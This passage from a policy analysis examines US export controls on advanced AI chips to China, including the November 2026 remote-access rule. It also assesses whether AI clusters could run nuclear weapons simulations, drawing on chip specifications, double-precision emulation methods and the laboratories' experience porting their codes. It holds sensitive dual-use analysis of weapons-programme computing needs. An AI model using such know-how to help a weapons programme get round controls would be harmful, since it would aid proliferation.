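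In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the rules by replacing the normal refusal with case-by-case decisions for certain chips going to China and Macau. These chips could have a TPP of up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit of 4,800, so Nvidia's H200 qualified. BIS said the change was needed to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Presumably it also hoped that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. BIS still refused to allow sales to military users, but it now thought the benefits of selling a fast chip to a civilian buyer could outweigh the risk of misuse.

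The history of weapons computing supports some of these arguments much better than others. The record since 1945 is directly relevant to concerns about simulation, and it shows that a laboratory with good test data can do a lot with modest computers. It offers little evidence about the danger of an AI model that advises designers, writes their programs or steers a weapon. Training such a model takes thousands of chips working at low precision, so TPP is a reasonable measure of the capacity to build one, but a poor measure of the capacity to simulate a warhead.

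### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting advanced chips abroad, especially in South-East Asia. A company in Beijing could train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the administration released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts this practice. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Because it is an interim final rule, the public can still comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it. The new rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule.

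The text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. BIS argued that people could rent large amounts of computing power to train or run advanced models for military and intelligence purposes. Its first example was developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. The others were cyber-espionage and cyber-attacks, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

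A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, companies from restricted places with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100s or, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The restricted places include China (with Hong Kong), Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

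According to Holland & Knight, a licence may also be necessary if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. If two data centres share their workloads and work as a single system, BIS adds their capacity together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the work between them. Two linked sites that each rented 7 million TPP to Chinese companies would be over the limit, at 14 million.

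The supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the supplier may be presumed to have known of the prohibited use. National Law Review (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. These checks establish who the customer is but don't show what it computes.

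One exception does depend on the computation. Data centres may provide computing power without a licence for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Somebody then has to verify that the customer runs nothing else on the chips, which is the same problem that inspectors could not solve in the 1990s.

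BIS separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. American companies are exempt in these five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. With these additions, BIS now requires such licences for about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that officials normally refuse most applications for China but normally approve those for the United Arab Emirates.

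The TPP limit of 12 million suits a rule about training AI models better than one about weapons simulation. Northwestern Polytechnical University ordered 24 A100s for structural and airflow calculations. Each has a TPP of about 5,000, so together they come to about 120,000, or one per cent of the limit. A weapons institute that rented the same number abroad would not by itself reach the limit. BIS would have to rely on its older controls on weapons programmes and listed organisations, which would require someone to know who the customer was.

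### Can BIS regulate rented computing power?

BIS controls exports, and renting out a computer does not obviously export anything. For years the bureau agreed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the new rule came out. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power.

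BIS answers that it is regulating the use of American chips, which it says it has always been able to do, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers both exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Act defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

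This argument is strongest when a supplier has not yet shipped the chips and knows that a Chinese company will use them. Requiring a licence then resembles an ordinary end-use control. The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad, because it depends on treating a change of customer as a change in the chip's use or user. The data centre operator still owns and runs the chips, and before the new rule BIS had told cloud companies that their customers were not receiving an export.

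The legal basis for the treatment of existing contracts looks even weaker. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to companies from the restricted countries have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The threatened penalty is "future export restrictions". This threat could work even if a court would not uphold the requirement, because a data centre that expects to buy more American chips cannot easily do without its supplier.

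The 2023 rule requires licences for chips exported "for" a company from a restricted country. Holland & Knight reports that BIS also said this wording had always covered chips that such a company bought indirectly, as well as data centres where it used more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". They are hard to reconcile with the bureau's advice on cloud services, though BIS could reply that its advice was about renting computers, not exporting chips bought on a customer's behalf.

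### Security or economics?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is general-purpose and that officials cannot trace what each chip does. The nuclear weapons laboratory's purchases from small resellers show how hard tracing is. If officials cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, they have to restrict both or neither. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. But according to VOA, he also said it would protect American leadership in the race for superintelligence, which is a different aim from keeping chips out of weapons laboratories.

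The Chinese government regards the security argument as a pretext. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security." He also called the rule economic coercion in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Both ministries have an interest in the matter, but American documents partly support their complaint. The 2022 rule described China's ability to make advanced chips as contrary to American interests. The summary of the December 2024 rules mentions harm to the Chinese chip industry as an aim, and BIS relaxed the limits in January 2026, citing AI leadership.

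Other critics focused on the timing of the November rule. Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, told Global Times that the rule was hasty and reflected domestic political pressure and rivalry between departments. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed it to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as head of Nvidia the previous week. The announcement shows some sign of rivalry, since BIS (2026) took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Even if these critics are right, the rule could still address a real danger.

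If weapons simulation were the main worry, officials would probably limit chips by their double-precision speed, and they would care about small purchases by weapons institutes. They would have little reason to leave rentals of several hundred chips outside the data-centre rule. The actual rules fit better with an attempt to limit China's ability to train and run large AI models. This aim is partly economic, because the same models are commercial products, but it also concerns security if such models have important military uses. The exception for recommendation systems counts against a purely economic motive, because these systems are valuable to Chinese online shops and social media companies, and a government that only wanted to harm those companies would be unlikely to exempt them.

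Nvidia's argument that China has enough chips of its own is more plausible for weapons simulation than for the largest AI models. Those models need many thousands of chips, and Chinese companies keep seeking American ones for them, both in China and abroad. If Chinese chips are in short supply, the controls will slow those companies well before they slow a nuclear weapons laboratory.

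## Can an AI cluster run weapons simulations?

Many AI clusters could run weapons simulations, but how well depends heavily on the chips. Nvidia's H100 has enough double-precision hardware to be used in large scientific computers. Its newer B300 is far faster at AI work but has hardly any double-precision hardware. American export rules rate both chips by total processing performance (TPP), which doesn't reflect this difference.

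### A weapons supercomputer and an AI cluster

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the fastest computer listed for an American weapons laboratory. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, gives the machine's theoretical peak as 2,821 petaflop/s in double precision and its measured speed as 1,809 petaflop/s on Linpack, a program that solves one very large set of linear equations.

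Eagle, a cluster of H100s in Microsoft's cloud, is seventh in the same ranking. Its peak is 847 petaflop/s, and it reached 561 on Linpack, about 31 per cent of El Capitan's speed. The top ten had not changed by November, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

Nvidia's data sheet lists two double-precision speeds for the fastest version of the H100. Its ordinary arithmetic units perform 34 trillion operations a second (34 teraflop/s), and its matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, reach 67 teraflop/s. Only calculations that can be arranged as matrix multiplications get the higher speed. Linpack is one of these, and Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputer hardware, calculates from TOP500 results that H100 machines reach 55 to 59 teraflop/s per chip on it. At that rate, matching El Capitan's Linpack speed would take 31,000 to 33,000 H100s.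 Eagle's peak speed implies that it has at least 12,600 chips, so it reached no more than about 44 teraflop/s per chip. At Eagle's rate, matching El Capitan would take more than 40,000.

AI companies have clusters much larger than that, but most never appear in the ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Epoch AI that the two biggest AI sites have the computing power of about 2.12 million H100s. That many actual H100s would have a double-precision peak of 72,000 petaflop/s on their ordinary units, some 25 times El Capitan's. But the estimate is in "H100 equivalents", which measure AI performance. About 930,000 B300s would give the same total at 8-bit precision, with a double-precision peak less than half of El Capitan's. Estimates of the world's AI computing power are therefore a very poor guide to how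 much simulation it could support.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The American rule of November 2026 sets its limit for data centres that serve Chinese companies at 12 million TPP. The double-precision speed at that limit follows from manufacturers' specifications, though they need some care. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraflop/s for the H100 at 16 bits, but the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a neural network. A footnote on the Nvidia data sheet says that the speed is half as high without it. That leaves 989.4 teraflop/s. Multiplying this by the bit length gives the TPP:

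989.4 × 16 = about 15,830

Dividing 12 million by 15,830 gives 758 chips, close to the published estimate of 750. Their combined peak is about 26 petaflop/s on their ordinary units (758 × 34 teraflop/s) and 51 on their matrix units. Sequoia, a now-retired IBM supercomputer at Livermore for the weapons programme, had a peak of about 20. A data centre could therefore rent out somewhat more computing power than Sequoia had, in about 95 servers of eight chips each, without reaching the limit. Those servers would also be well below the 100 petaflop/s at which the rules define a supercomputer.

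Nvidia's later chips differ widely in double-precision speed. According to Nvidia's server specifications, eight B200s peak at 296 teraflop/s, or 37 each, while eight B300s peak at 10, or 1.25 each. Lockwood puts the B300 at 1.2, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* puts it at 1.39, so the sources agree that Nvidia removed nearly all of the double-precision hardware. The B300 is faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic. Eight B300s do 108,000 teraflop/s at 4 bits without sparsity, so each has a TPP of 13,500 × 4 = 54,000.

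| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips in 12 million TPP | Combined double-precision peak | Combined memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 758 | 26 petaflop/s (51 on matrix units) | 2.5 petabytes a second |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 12 petaflop/s | 2.7 petabytes a second |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 0.28 petaflop/s | 1.8 petabytes a second |

A cluster of B300s has about a ninetieth of the double-precision speed of an H100 cluster with the same TPP, even without counting the matrix units. The TPP formula allows an even wider range. If a chip's highest TPP came from double precision, a cluster with 12 million TPP would reach 12,000,000 ÷ 64 = 187,500 teraflop/s, or 187.5 petaflop/s, in double precision.

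The B300 cluster would still be powerful by historical standards. Its 0.28 petaflop/s is nearly three times the speed the Energy Department wanted to reach by 2004 for stockpile stewardship.

### One chip and a million MTOPS

The Cox Committee's figure of a million MTOPS for a complete three-dimensional model of a warhead is equivalent to very roughly one teraflop/s. A single H100 does 34 teraflop/s on its ordinary units.

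The conversion could be wrong by half or more. One processor of the Cray C90 had a peak of about a billion floating-point operations a second but was rated at 1,437 MTOPS. At that ratio, a million MTOPS is only 0.7 teraflop/s, and an H100 would rate nearly 50 million MTOPS instead of 34 million. The formula also predates chips with thousands of arithmetic units and wasn't designed for them. The broad result still holds because the gap is so large, and even a B300 rates around a million MTOPS.

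A single chip can therefore do arithmetic faster than the computers that the committee considered adequate for three-dimensional models, but it may still be inadequate because the simulation also has to fit in its memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for ten billion double-precision numbers at eight bytes each. If a code keeps a hundred numbers for every cell, the chip can hold 100 million cells, or a cube with about 460 cells along each side. That is a useful three-dimensional grid, but it leaves no memory for working space or for tracking much more in each cell.

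### Why peak speed overstates useful speed

An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, or about 420 billion double-precision numbers. Its ordinary double-precision units can do 34 trillion operations a second, so a program has to do about 80 operations on each number it reads to use them fully. A large matrix multiplication can do that because it uses each number many times, but a program that updates a grid often does only a few operations on each value.

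Results from El Capitan show the effect. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, or HPCG, solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so it fetches a lot of data for each operation. El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflop/s on this test, or 0.6 per cent of its peak, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* reports 16,700 petaflop/s, almost a thousand times as much, on a test that lets the same computer do most of the work in low precision.

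Japan's Fugaku has less than a fifth of El Capitan's peak speed but scored 16.00 petaflop/s on HPCG, only 8 per cent less than El Capitan. Peak speed alone is therefore a poor guide to how the two compare for this kind of work.

Machines with Nvidia chips do not seem to be at a particular disadvantage on this test. The largest newcomer to the November list, South Korea's Hanggang, uses chips that combine a processor with a graphics chip of the H100's generation. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives its speed as 342.6 petaflop/s on Linpack and 4.29 on HPCG. Its ratio of HPCG speed to Linpack speed is slightly higher than El Capitan's. At the same ratio, 758 H100s would reach around half a petaflop/s on HPCG, about 3 per cent of El Capitan's score.

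HPCG resembles many scientific programs, but it is not a weapons code. The best public evidence on weapons codes is in the National Academies' *Disruptions to the Computing Technology Ecosystem for Stockpile Stewardship* (2023), part of a study for the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories. Los Alamos gave the study committee measurements from several of its codes. The size and speed of the memory usually limited their performance, and floating-point speed rarely did. In tests of two codes that compute the movement of fluids and shock waves, double-precision operations made up 2 to 7 per cent of the total, apparently of all instructions. Much of the rest fetch data, work out where it is stored or decide what to do next. The main exception was a code that computes radiation, where the share was 26 per cent and floating-point speed may have limited performance.

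Livermore's measurements were similar. Several of its codes ran much faster on graphics chips, but memory still limited them more often than arithmetic did. Los Alamos also tried its two fluid codes on new Intel processors with high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. The codes ran about eight times as fast without changes, though some of the gain probably came from the newer processors themselves.

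Given these findings, the B300 looks much more useful than its double-precision peak suggests, because its memory is more than twice as fast as the H100's. Suppose a program does two operations on every number it fetches. An H100 can fetch 420 billion numbers a second, so it does about 0.84 teraflop/s. A B300 can fetch 8 terabytes a second, or a trillion numbers, which would allow 2 teraflop/s, but its arithmetic units can do only 1.25. That is still about 50% faster than the H100. The two chips run at about the same speed at three operations per number, and at twenty the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

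At two operations per number, the table's cluster of 758 H100s would do about 0.63 petaflop/s and its cluster of 222 B300s about 0.28, so a ninetyfold difference in peak speed shrinks to a little over twofold. This calculation assumes that both chips read their memory at full speed, which programs with irregular data rarely achieve. Such programs also reuse some numbers held in small, fast memories on the chip, which favours the H100. The real gap for a given weapons code could be anywhere between twofold and ninetyfold, and no test of such a code on a B300 has been published. The peak speed on the specification sheet doesn't show that a cluster of B300s could not run a weapons code, because it is the measure these codes depend on least.

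### Memory, network and storage

Each of the three clusters in the table has about 60 terabytes of fast memory. At the same hundred numbers per cell, that is enough for a grid with more than 4,000 cells along each side. Lux, a new American machine for science and AI, has 1.1 petabytes, about eighteen times as much. The servers also have ordinary memory. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes an eight-chip B300 server that takes up to 8 terabytes. A simulation too big for the fast memory could keep part of its data in ordinary memory, but it would run far more slowly whenever it needed that part.

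AI clusters have very fast networks, unlike the clusters of ordinary computers that slow networks held back around 2000. Companies pay for this speed because training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly combine their results. Eagle uses InfiniBand, as does JUPITER, a German supercomputer for science that reached exactly 1,000 petaflop/s on Linpack. El Capitan uses HPE's Slingshot-11, as do the American science machines Frontier and Aurora.

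The Supermicro server connects each chip to the network at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. Whether that is enough depends on how the programmer divides up the grid. Each chip takes a block of cells and exchanges the outermost layer with its neighbours at every step. At a hundred numbers per cell, a B300's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold a block about 710 cells on a side. The chip takes 36 milliseconds to read the whole block once. The network can send the outer layer, about 2.4 gigabytes, in 24 milliseconds while the chip works on the interior, which is fast enough to keep up.

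Now suppose the laboratory wants the answer sooner and divides the same grid among eight times as many chips. Each block is half as wide, with an eighth of the cells but a quarter of the surface, so reading it takes 4.5 milliseconds and sending the outer layer takes 6. The chips now wait for the network, and eight times as much hardware gives only about six times the speed. Dividing the grid further widens this gap. The National Academies study, as quoted by The Next Platform, found that adding computers to a problem of fixed size has had only limited success, because communication soon takes up most of the time. El Capitan has the same problem, which comes from large simulations in general more than from AI clusters. Codes that send many small messages, or that must compute a total across all the chips before continuing, run into it with fewer chips.

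Storage is the easiest part for a cluster owner to change, because the owner can add shared storage without replacing any chips. A long simulation saves its state at intervals so that it can restart after a fault, and it also writes out results for later study. Saving sixty terabytes of memory would take a minute at a terabyte a second, or 16 minutes at a sixteenth of that speed. AI companies also save the state of their training runs, so a large cluster will normally have some kind of shared storage already. The eight drive bays in each Supermicro server would not replace it, because a fault in a server could make its saved data unavailable.

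### Double precision from low-precision chips

A chip with little double-precision hardware can still produce double-precision results by combining many low-precision operations. The leading method is the Ozaki scheme. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) describes how it splits each number into slices, multiplies the slices separately and adds up the results. (DGEMM is the standard name for double-precision matrix multiplication.)

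School arithmetic uses the same trick. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting it into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four products are:

- 12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000 in its proper place;
- 12 × 78 = 936, worth 93,600;
- 34 × 56 = 1,904, worth 190,400;
- 34 × 78 = 2,652.

They add up to 7,006,652, the exact answer. The method takes four multiplications instead of one, and the number rises quickly with more slices. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. An 8-bit floating-point format usually keeps four, so a simple version of the scheme needs about 14 slices. That makes 196 products, but the program can skip those too small to affect the result, leaving about 105. A B300 does about 4,500 teraflop/s at 8 bits. Dividing by 105 gives roughly 43 teraflop/s of emulated double precision, which is over thirty times the chip's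 native double-precision speed and faster than an H100's ordinary double-precision units. This is a theoretical ceiling that excludes the time needed to split the numbers and combine the results.

A second version of the scheme, published in 2025, avoids the rapid growth by using remainders. To multiply 13 by 5, for example, a program can find their remainders, which are 4 and 5 when dividing by 9, and 3 and 5 when dividing by 10. Multiplying each pair gives 20 and 15, which leave remainders of 2 and 5 when divided by 9 and 10 respectively. The only whole number below 90 with those remainders is 65, which is the answer. This takes one small multiplication for each divisor, so the number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of divisors, not its square.

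Researchers have tested these methods on matrix multiplication, which is widely used in civilian science. Mukunoki and colleagues obtained results as accurate as double precision from Nvidia's matrix units. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura later improved a version that uses 8-bit integers, and got more work per watt than from native double-precision hardware. But Nvidia has also cut the speed of integer arithmetic on the B300, to about a twenty-fifth of the B200's, so that version would run poorly there. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed that 8-bit floating-point units also work, and that they were competitive with 16-bit units on chips where they ran about twice as fast. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) adapts both versions of the scheme to 4-bit numbers, the format in which the newest AI chips are fastest.

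This method can lose accuracy in physical simulations, which often mix very large and very small quantities. The slices of the numbers in a row or column share a common scale, so a tiny number alongside an enormous one may lose most of its digits unless the program adds slices. Extra slices slow the calculation, and the program has to check its data to know how many it needs. Guaranteeing accuracy on any input is harder than matching double precision on convenient test data.

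A more serious objection for weapons work is that the scheme speeds up little besides matrix multiplication. Los Alamos's list of common calculations in its weapons codes includes multiplying full matrices, for which arithmetic speed is a bottleneck. But the list also includes grid updates, which are limited by memory speed; methods that follow individual particles, which are slowed by delays in memory and the network; and equations with mostly zero coefficients, which depend on communication. Faster emulated arithmetic would not help much with these last three.

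An older technique, which also works for ordinary arithmetic, represents one precise number as the sum of two 32-bit numbers. It needs perhaps ten to twenty operations for each one it replaces. A B300 does 75 teraflop/s at 32 bits, so this might give it 4 to 7 teraflop/s, several times its native 64-bit speed, though with slightly less precision than true 64-bit arithmetic. Programmers can also do most of a calculation in low precision and then correct the errors in double precision, as El Capitan did for its fastest result. All of these techniques require changes to the software, so a B300 cluster would be less convenient for a weapons laboratory than a machine that needs no such changes. They are still a good reason not to treat the lack of double-precision hardware as a safeguard.

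Nvidia now marks emulated peak speeds with a footnote in its specifications. Anyone assessing a chip for simulation therefore has to check whether a quoted double-precision figure is native or emulated.

### What the laboratories are buying

In 2023, the National Academies committee worried that the market was moving away from the weapons laboratories' needs. Chip companies were designing for AI and cloud computing, which "overlap only in part" with what weapons simulations require. The committee thought there might be no company willing to take the financial risk of building a future machine for the laboratories. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* raises a similar concern for science as a whole and presents emulation as a partial remedy.

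So far the laboratories have been able to buy chips that handle both simulation and AI. El Capitan uses AMD's Instinct MI300A, from the same family as the AI chips AMD sells to cloud companies. Lux, which opened this November at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory that does not design nuclear weapons, uses a later chip from that family. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives Lux's peak as 317 petaflop/s in double precision and 20,000 petaflop/s at 8 bits. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that it reached 220.79 petaflop/s on Linpack. Oak Ridge says that Lux runs traditional simulations alongside AI training.

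Lux's 8-bit speed corresponds to 160 million TPP. A part of Lux at the 12 million TPP limit would have about 24 petaflop/s of double precision, nearly as much as the H100 cluster and around 85 times as much as the B300s. AMD's chip is about as recent as the B300, so the B300's low double-precision speed is one company's choice for one product, and regulators cannot assume that later AI chips will share it.

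China has taken a different route with LineShine, which uses only Chinese-designed processors and has no AI chips or other accelerators. It replaced El Capitan at the top of the ranking in June 2026 with 2,198 petaflop/s on Linpack, and it also had the highest HPCG score, 22.00 petaflop/s. In low precision it ran at less than half of El Capitan's speed. LineShine is at the supercomputing centre in Shenzhen that the United States put on the Entity List in 2021. There is no public evidence that weapons designers use it, but a Chinese laboratory that wanted double precision would have less reason to adapt an AI cluster if it could get time on a machine like this.

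## What would a weapons programme need besides the chips?

A weapons laboratory with an AI cluster also needs a simulation code that can run on it, data to check the results, people who can judge them, and somewhere secure to work. It needs factories and test sites too, because a simulation produces only a design. According to GAO, President Clinton defended looser export limits in his 2000 reports to Congress by arguing that military uses required more than hardware and that most countries could do little of military value with fast computers. GAO found these justifications inadequate.

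### Moving the codes to graphics chips

American laboratories wrote most of their large weapons codes for ordinary processors. Graphics chips, the type that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI, are fast because they do thousands of simple operations at once, so programmers have to reorganise a code to give the chips that much work to do in parallel.

Lawrence Livermore had to prepare its software for Sierra, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Black, Bertsch and colleagues (2019), in *Sierra Center of Excellence*, recount that the laboratory signed a contract with IBM in mid-2014, accepted the machine in 2018 and moved it to classified work in early 2019. Staff from IBM and Nvidia spent about five years helping to prepare the software, and the work was still unfinished when the paper was written. Many of the codes had hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, and large teams had been developing them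 for 15 years or more. One team, whose code was in the older scientific language Fortran, reported over 60 problems to the developers of its compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The team needed nearly two years just to get the whole code to compile for the new chips.

*Lessons Learned from Porting LLNL Applications to Sierra* (Dawson, 2019) reports 78 contributors to this work, from at least 17 projects, teams and organisations, over more than four years. Four years of full-time work by all 78 would be 312 person-years, but the real figure was probably lower, since many of them must have had other duties.

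The gains were uneven. By Dawson's figures, a Sierra server could read its memory about 26 times as fast as the older server he compared it with. Black and colleagues report that four codes for fluid motion or radiation ran 7 to 16 times as fast, and an earthquake code 28 times. But Dawson found speedups of only 1.1 and 2 times in two tests of software that follows individual particles. Black and colleagues also warn that such ratios can look impressive only because nobody had tuned the old version.

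Rewriting a code can weaken its validation too. The new version may give slightly different answers, so the laboratory has to show that the code still matches the tests the old version matched. Dawson lists this among the requirements for the move, and says Livermore did not have the resources to repeat the whole process for every new machine.

Livermore's next machine, El Capitan, used AMD chips instead. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the third American weapons laboratory, AMD had almost none of the market for graphics chips in data centres in 2019, and its compiler was brand new. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) reports that Livermore's programmers began receiving small AMD test systems in 2020, and describes El Capitan as a test of ten years of investment in software. One of the programmers' codes was about 30 years old and had around 5,000 loops, the repeated calculations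 that programmers must adapt. They could not stop using it for long or rewrite most of it, so they converted it in place.

El Capitan moved to classified work at the end of March 2025, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's designers have since used it for the annual assessment of the stockpile, according to the lab's *ASC Newsletter Volume 8 Issue 3*. Los Alamos has taken longer, and in January 2026 it was still rewriting its codes and preparing to demonstrate three-dimensional simulations of the stockpile on El Capitan. *Translating knowledge* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a project leader who expected "significant development work" ahead.

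Another country might need less time. The Americans began when the programming tools were immature, and they had to keep their codes working on laptops and older machines throughout. A laboratory that starts now can use better tools and wouldn't have to convert everything at once. But it might lack the help that Livermore had. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2021) describes suppliers' staff working beside its programmers, and those with security clearances had access to classified codes. Nvidia and AMD would need a licence to offer this help to a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory. A Chinese chipmaker would not, so the laboratory has a reason to prefer Chinese chips even if they are slower.

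### Test data, people and factories

A weapons programme would also need test data, which a cluster does not supply. The American laboratories are still adding to their old test results with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that its giant laser produced a record 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy in April 2025, and says that such experiments provide data for certifying the performance of weapons.

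A weapons programme also needs experienced designers and programmers, who are harder to replace than files. The last American nuclear test was in 1992, so a designer who was 30 then is now about 64. Younger programmers are also hard to recruit. The National Academies study found that weapons codes rely on languages such as C++, while universities and much of industry now concentrate on others, including Python.

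Computing is also a small part of what a nuclear arsenal costs. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, cites an official estimate that operating and modernising US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. El Capitan cost $600 million, less than a thousandth of that. A government that can afford missiles, submarines and warhead factories can usually afford the computers too, although the lack of a cheap input can still delay an expensive programme.

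### Classified work on someone else's computers

A laboratory that rents a cluster has to trust its operator. The operator normally knows who is using the machine, when and how heavily, and may be able to copy data from its memory. Encryption protects stored files, but chips usually have to decrypt data before computing with it. Some newer AI chips can shield data from the operator during processing, but the customer must then trust the chip's maker, which for a Chinese weapons laboratory would be an American company. The laboratory's codes and test data are worth far more than the computing time, so it has good reason to keep them on its own premises.

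In 2023 the National Academies study considered whether the American laboratories could rent computing, and concluded that ordinary public cloud services were not an effective alternative to owning machines. This was partly for security and partly because renting suits customers whose needs rise and fall, while the laboratories keep even their largest machines busy. The Next Platform also doubted that cloud companies could take on this work without changing their prices. The study did not rule out private clouds, which a company builds or runs for one customer.

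The United States has since moved in that direction. In January 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, began a $10 million pilot with Amazon Web Services to test AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, created with Amazon, for information classified up to Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. The environment supports simulation as well as engineering and data analysis.

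NNSA calls it the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole agency, but it is not the first commercial cloud on the weapons complex's classified network. Sandia Lab News (2025) reported that a team had already installed Microsoft's secret cloud and office software there, mainly for collaboration and sharing information.

Conventional weapons companies have a similar option. In June 2026 Amazon announced a service that for the first time lets American defence contractors with security clearances run their own classified work directly on its secret cloud, according to MeriTalk.

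These arrangements work because the government has power over the operator. It can vet the staff, inspect the buildings and prosecute anyone who leaks. A Chinese laboratory that rented chips in Malaysia would have none of those powers, so a foreign cluster is a poor place to run nuclear weapons codes. An institute might accept the risk for less sensitive work, such as a general study of airflow. The laboratory could also use a company in China, as the military's logistics force did.

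### Who is short of computing power?

What a weapons programme needs besides the chips depends on what it is trying to build and how freely it can test. The table compares three kinds of programme. Its last row is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| | Nuclear state that has stopped testing | State seeking its first nuclear weapon | Developer of conventional missiles or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
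| Codes | Has them, but may need years to adapt them to AI chips | Needs only simple ones | Can build on civilian airflow and structural software |
| Test data | Has old results and cannot easily add to them | Has none from nuclear explosions | Can get more from wind tunnels and flights |
| Staff | Few designers with experience of nuclear tests | Few or none with weapons experience | Can recruit from civil aerospace |
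| Production | Has factories, which may need modernising | Needs nuclear material and plants to make it | Needs engines, materials and production lines |
| Is computing scarce? | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |

A nuclear state that has stopped testing has the most use for extra computing, because it has old test data but can no longer settle new questions with an explosion. An official says in *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team* (Service to America Medals) that NNSA could run about one advanced simulation a month before El Capitan and can now run hundreds a year. Even 200 a year would be nearly 17 times as many. The National Academies study describes a nearly unlimited supply of further problems. These accounts come from the laboratories and officials who want the machines, and more simulations do not necessarily mean better warheads. But the accounts are consistent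 with the heavy use of the existing computers.

The main obstacle for a state seeking its first nuclear weapon is usually obtaining the nuclear material. The Energy Department judged in 1998 that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs such a state would probably attempt.

Developers of conventional weapons are between these cases. They can still check their calculations against physical tests, so the calculations are easier to trust and can replace some of those tests. However, a small amount of computing may be useful, as Northwestern Polytechnical University's order for time on 24 Nvidia chips suggests. A developer with a few dozen chips may soon be held up more by engines, materials or test flights than by computing.

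Established nuclear states therefore stand to lose the most from controls on computing. But they also have the most money and industry to obtain computers some other way, as China did when it built LineShine.

### Surrogate models

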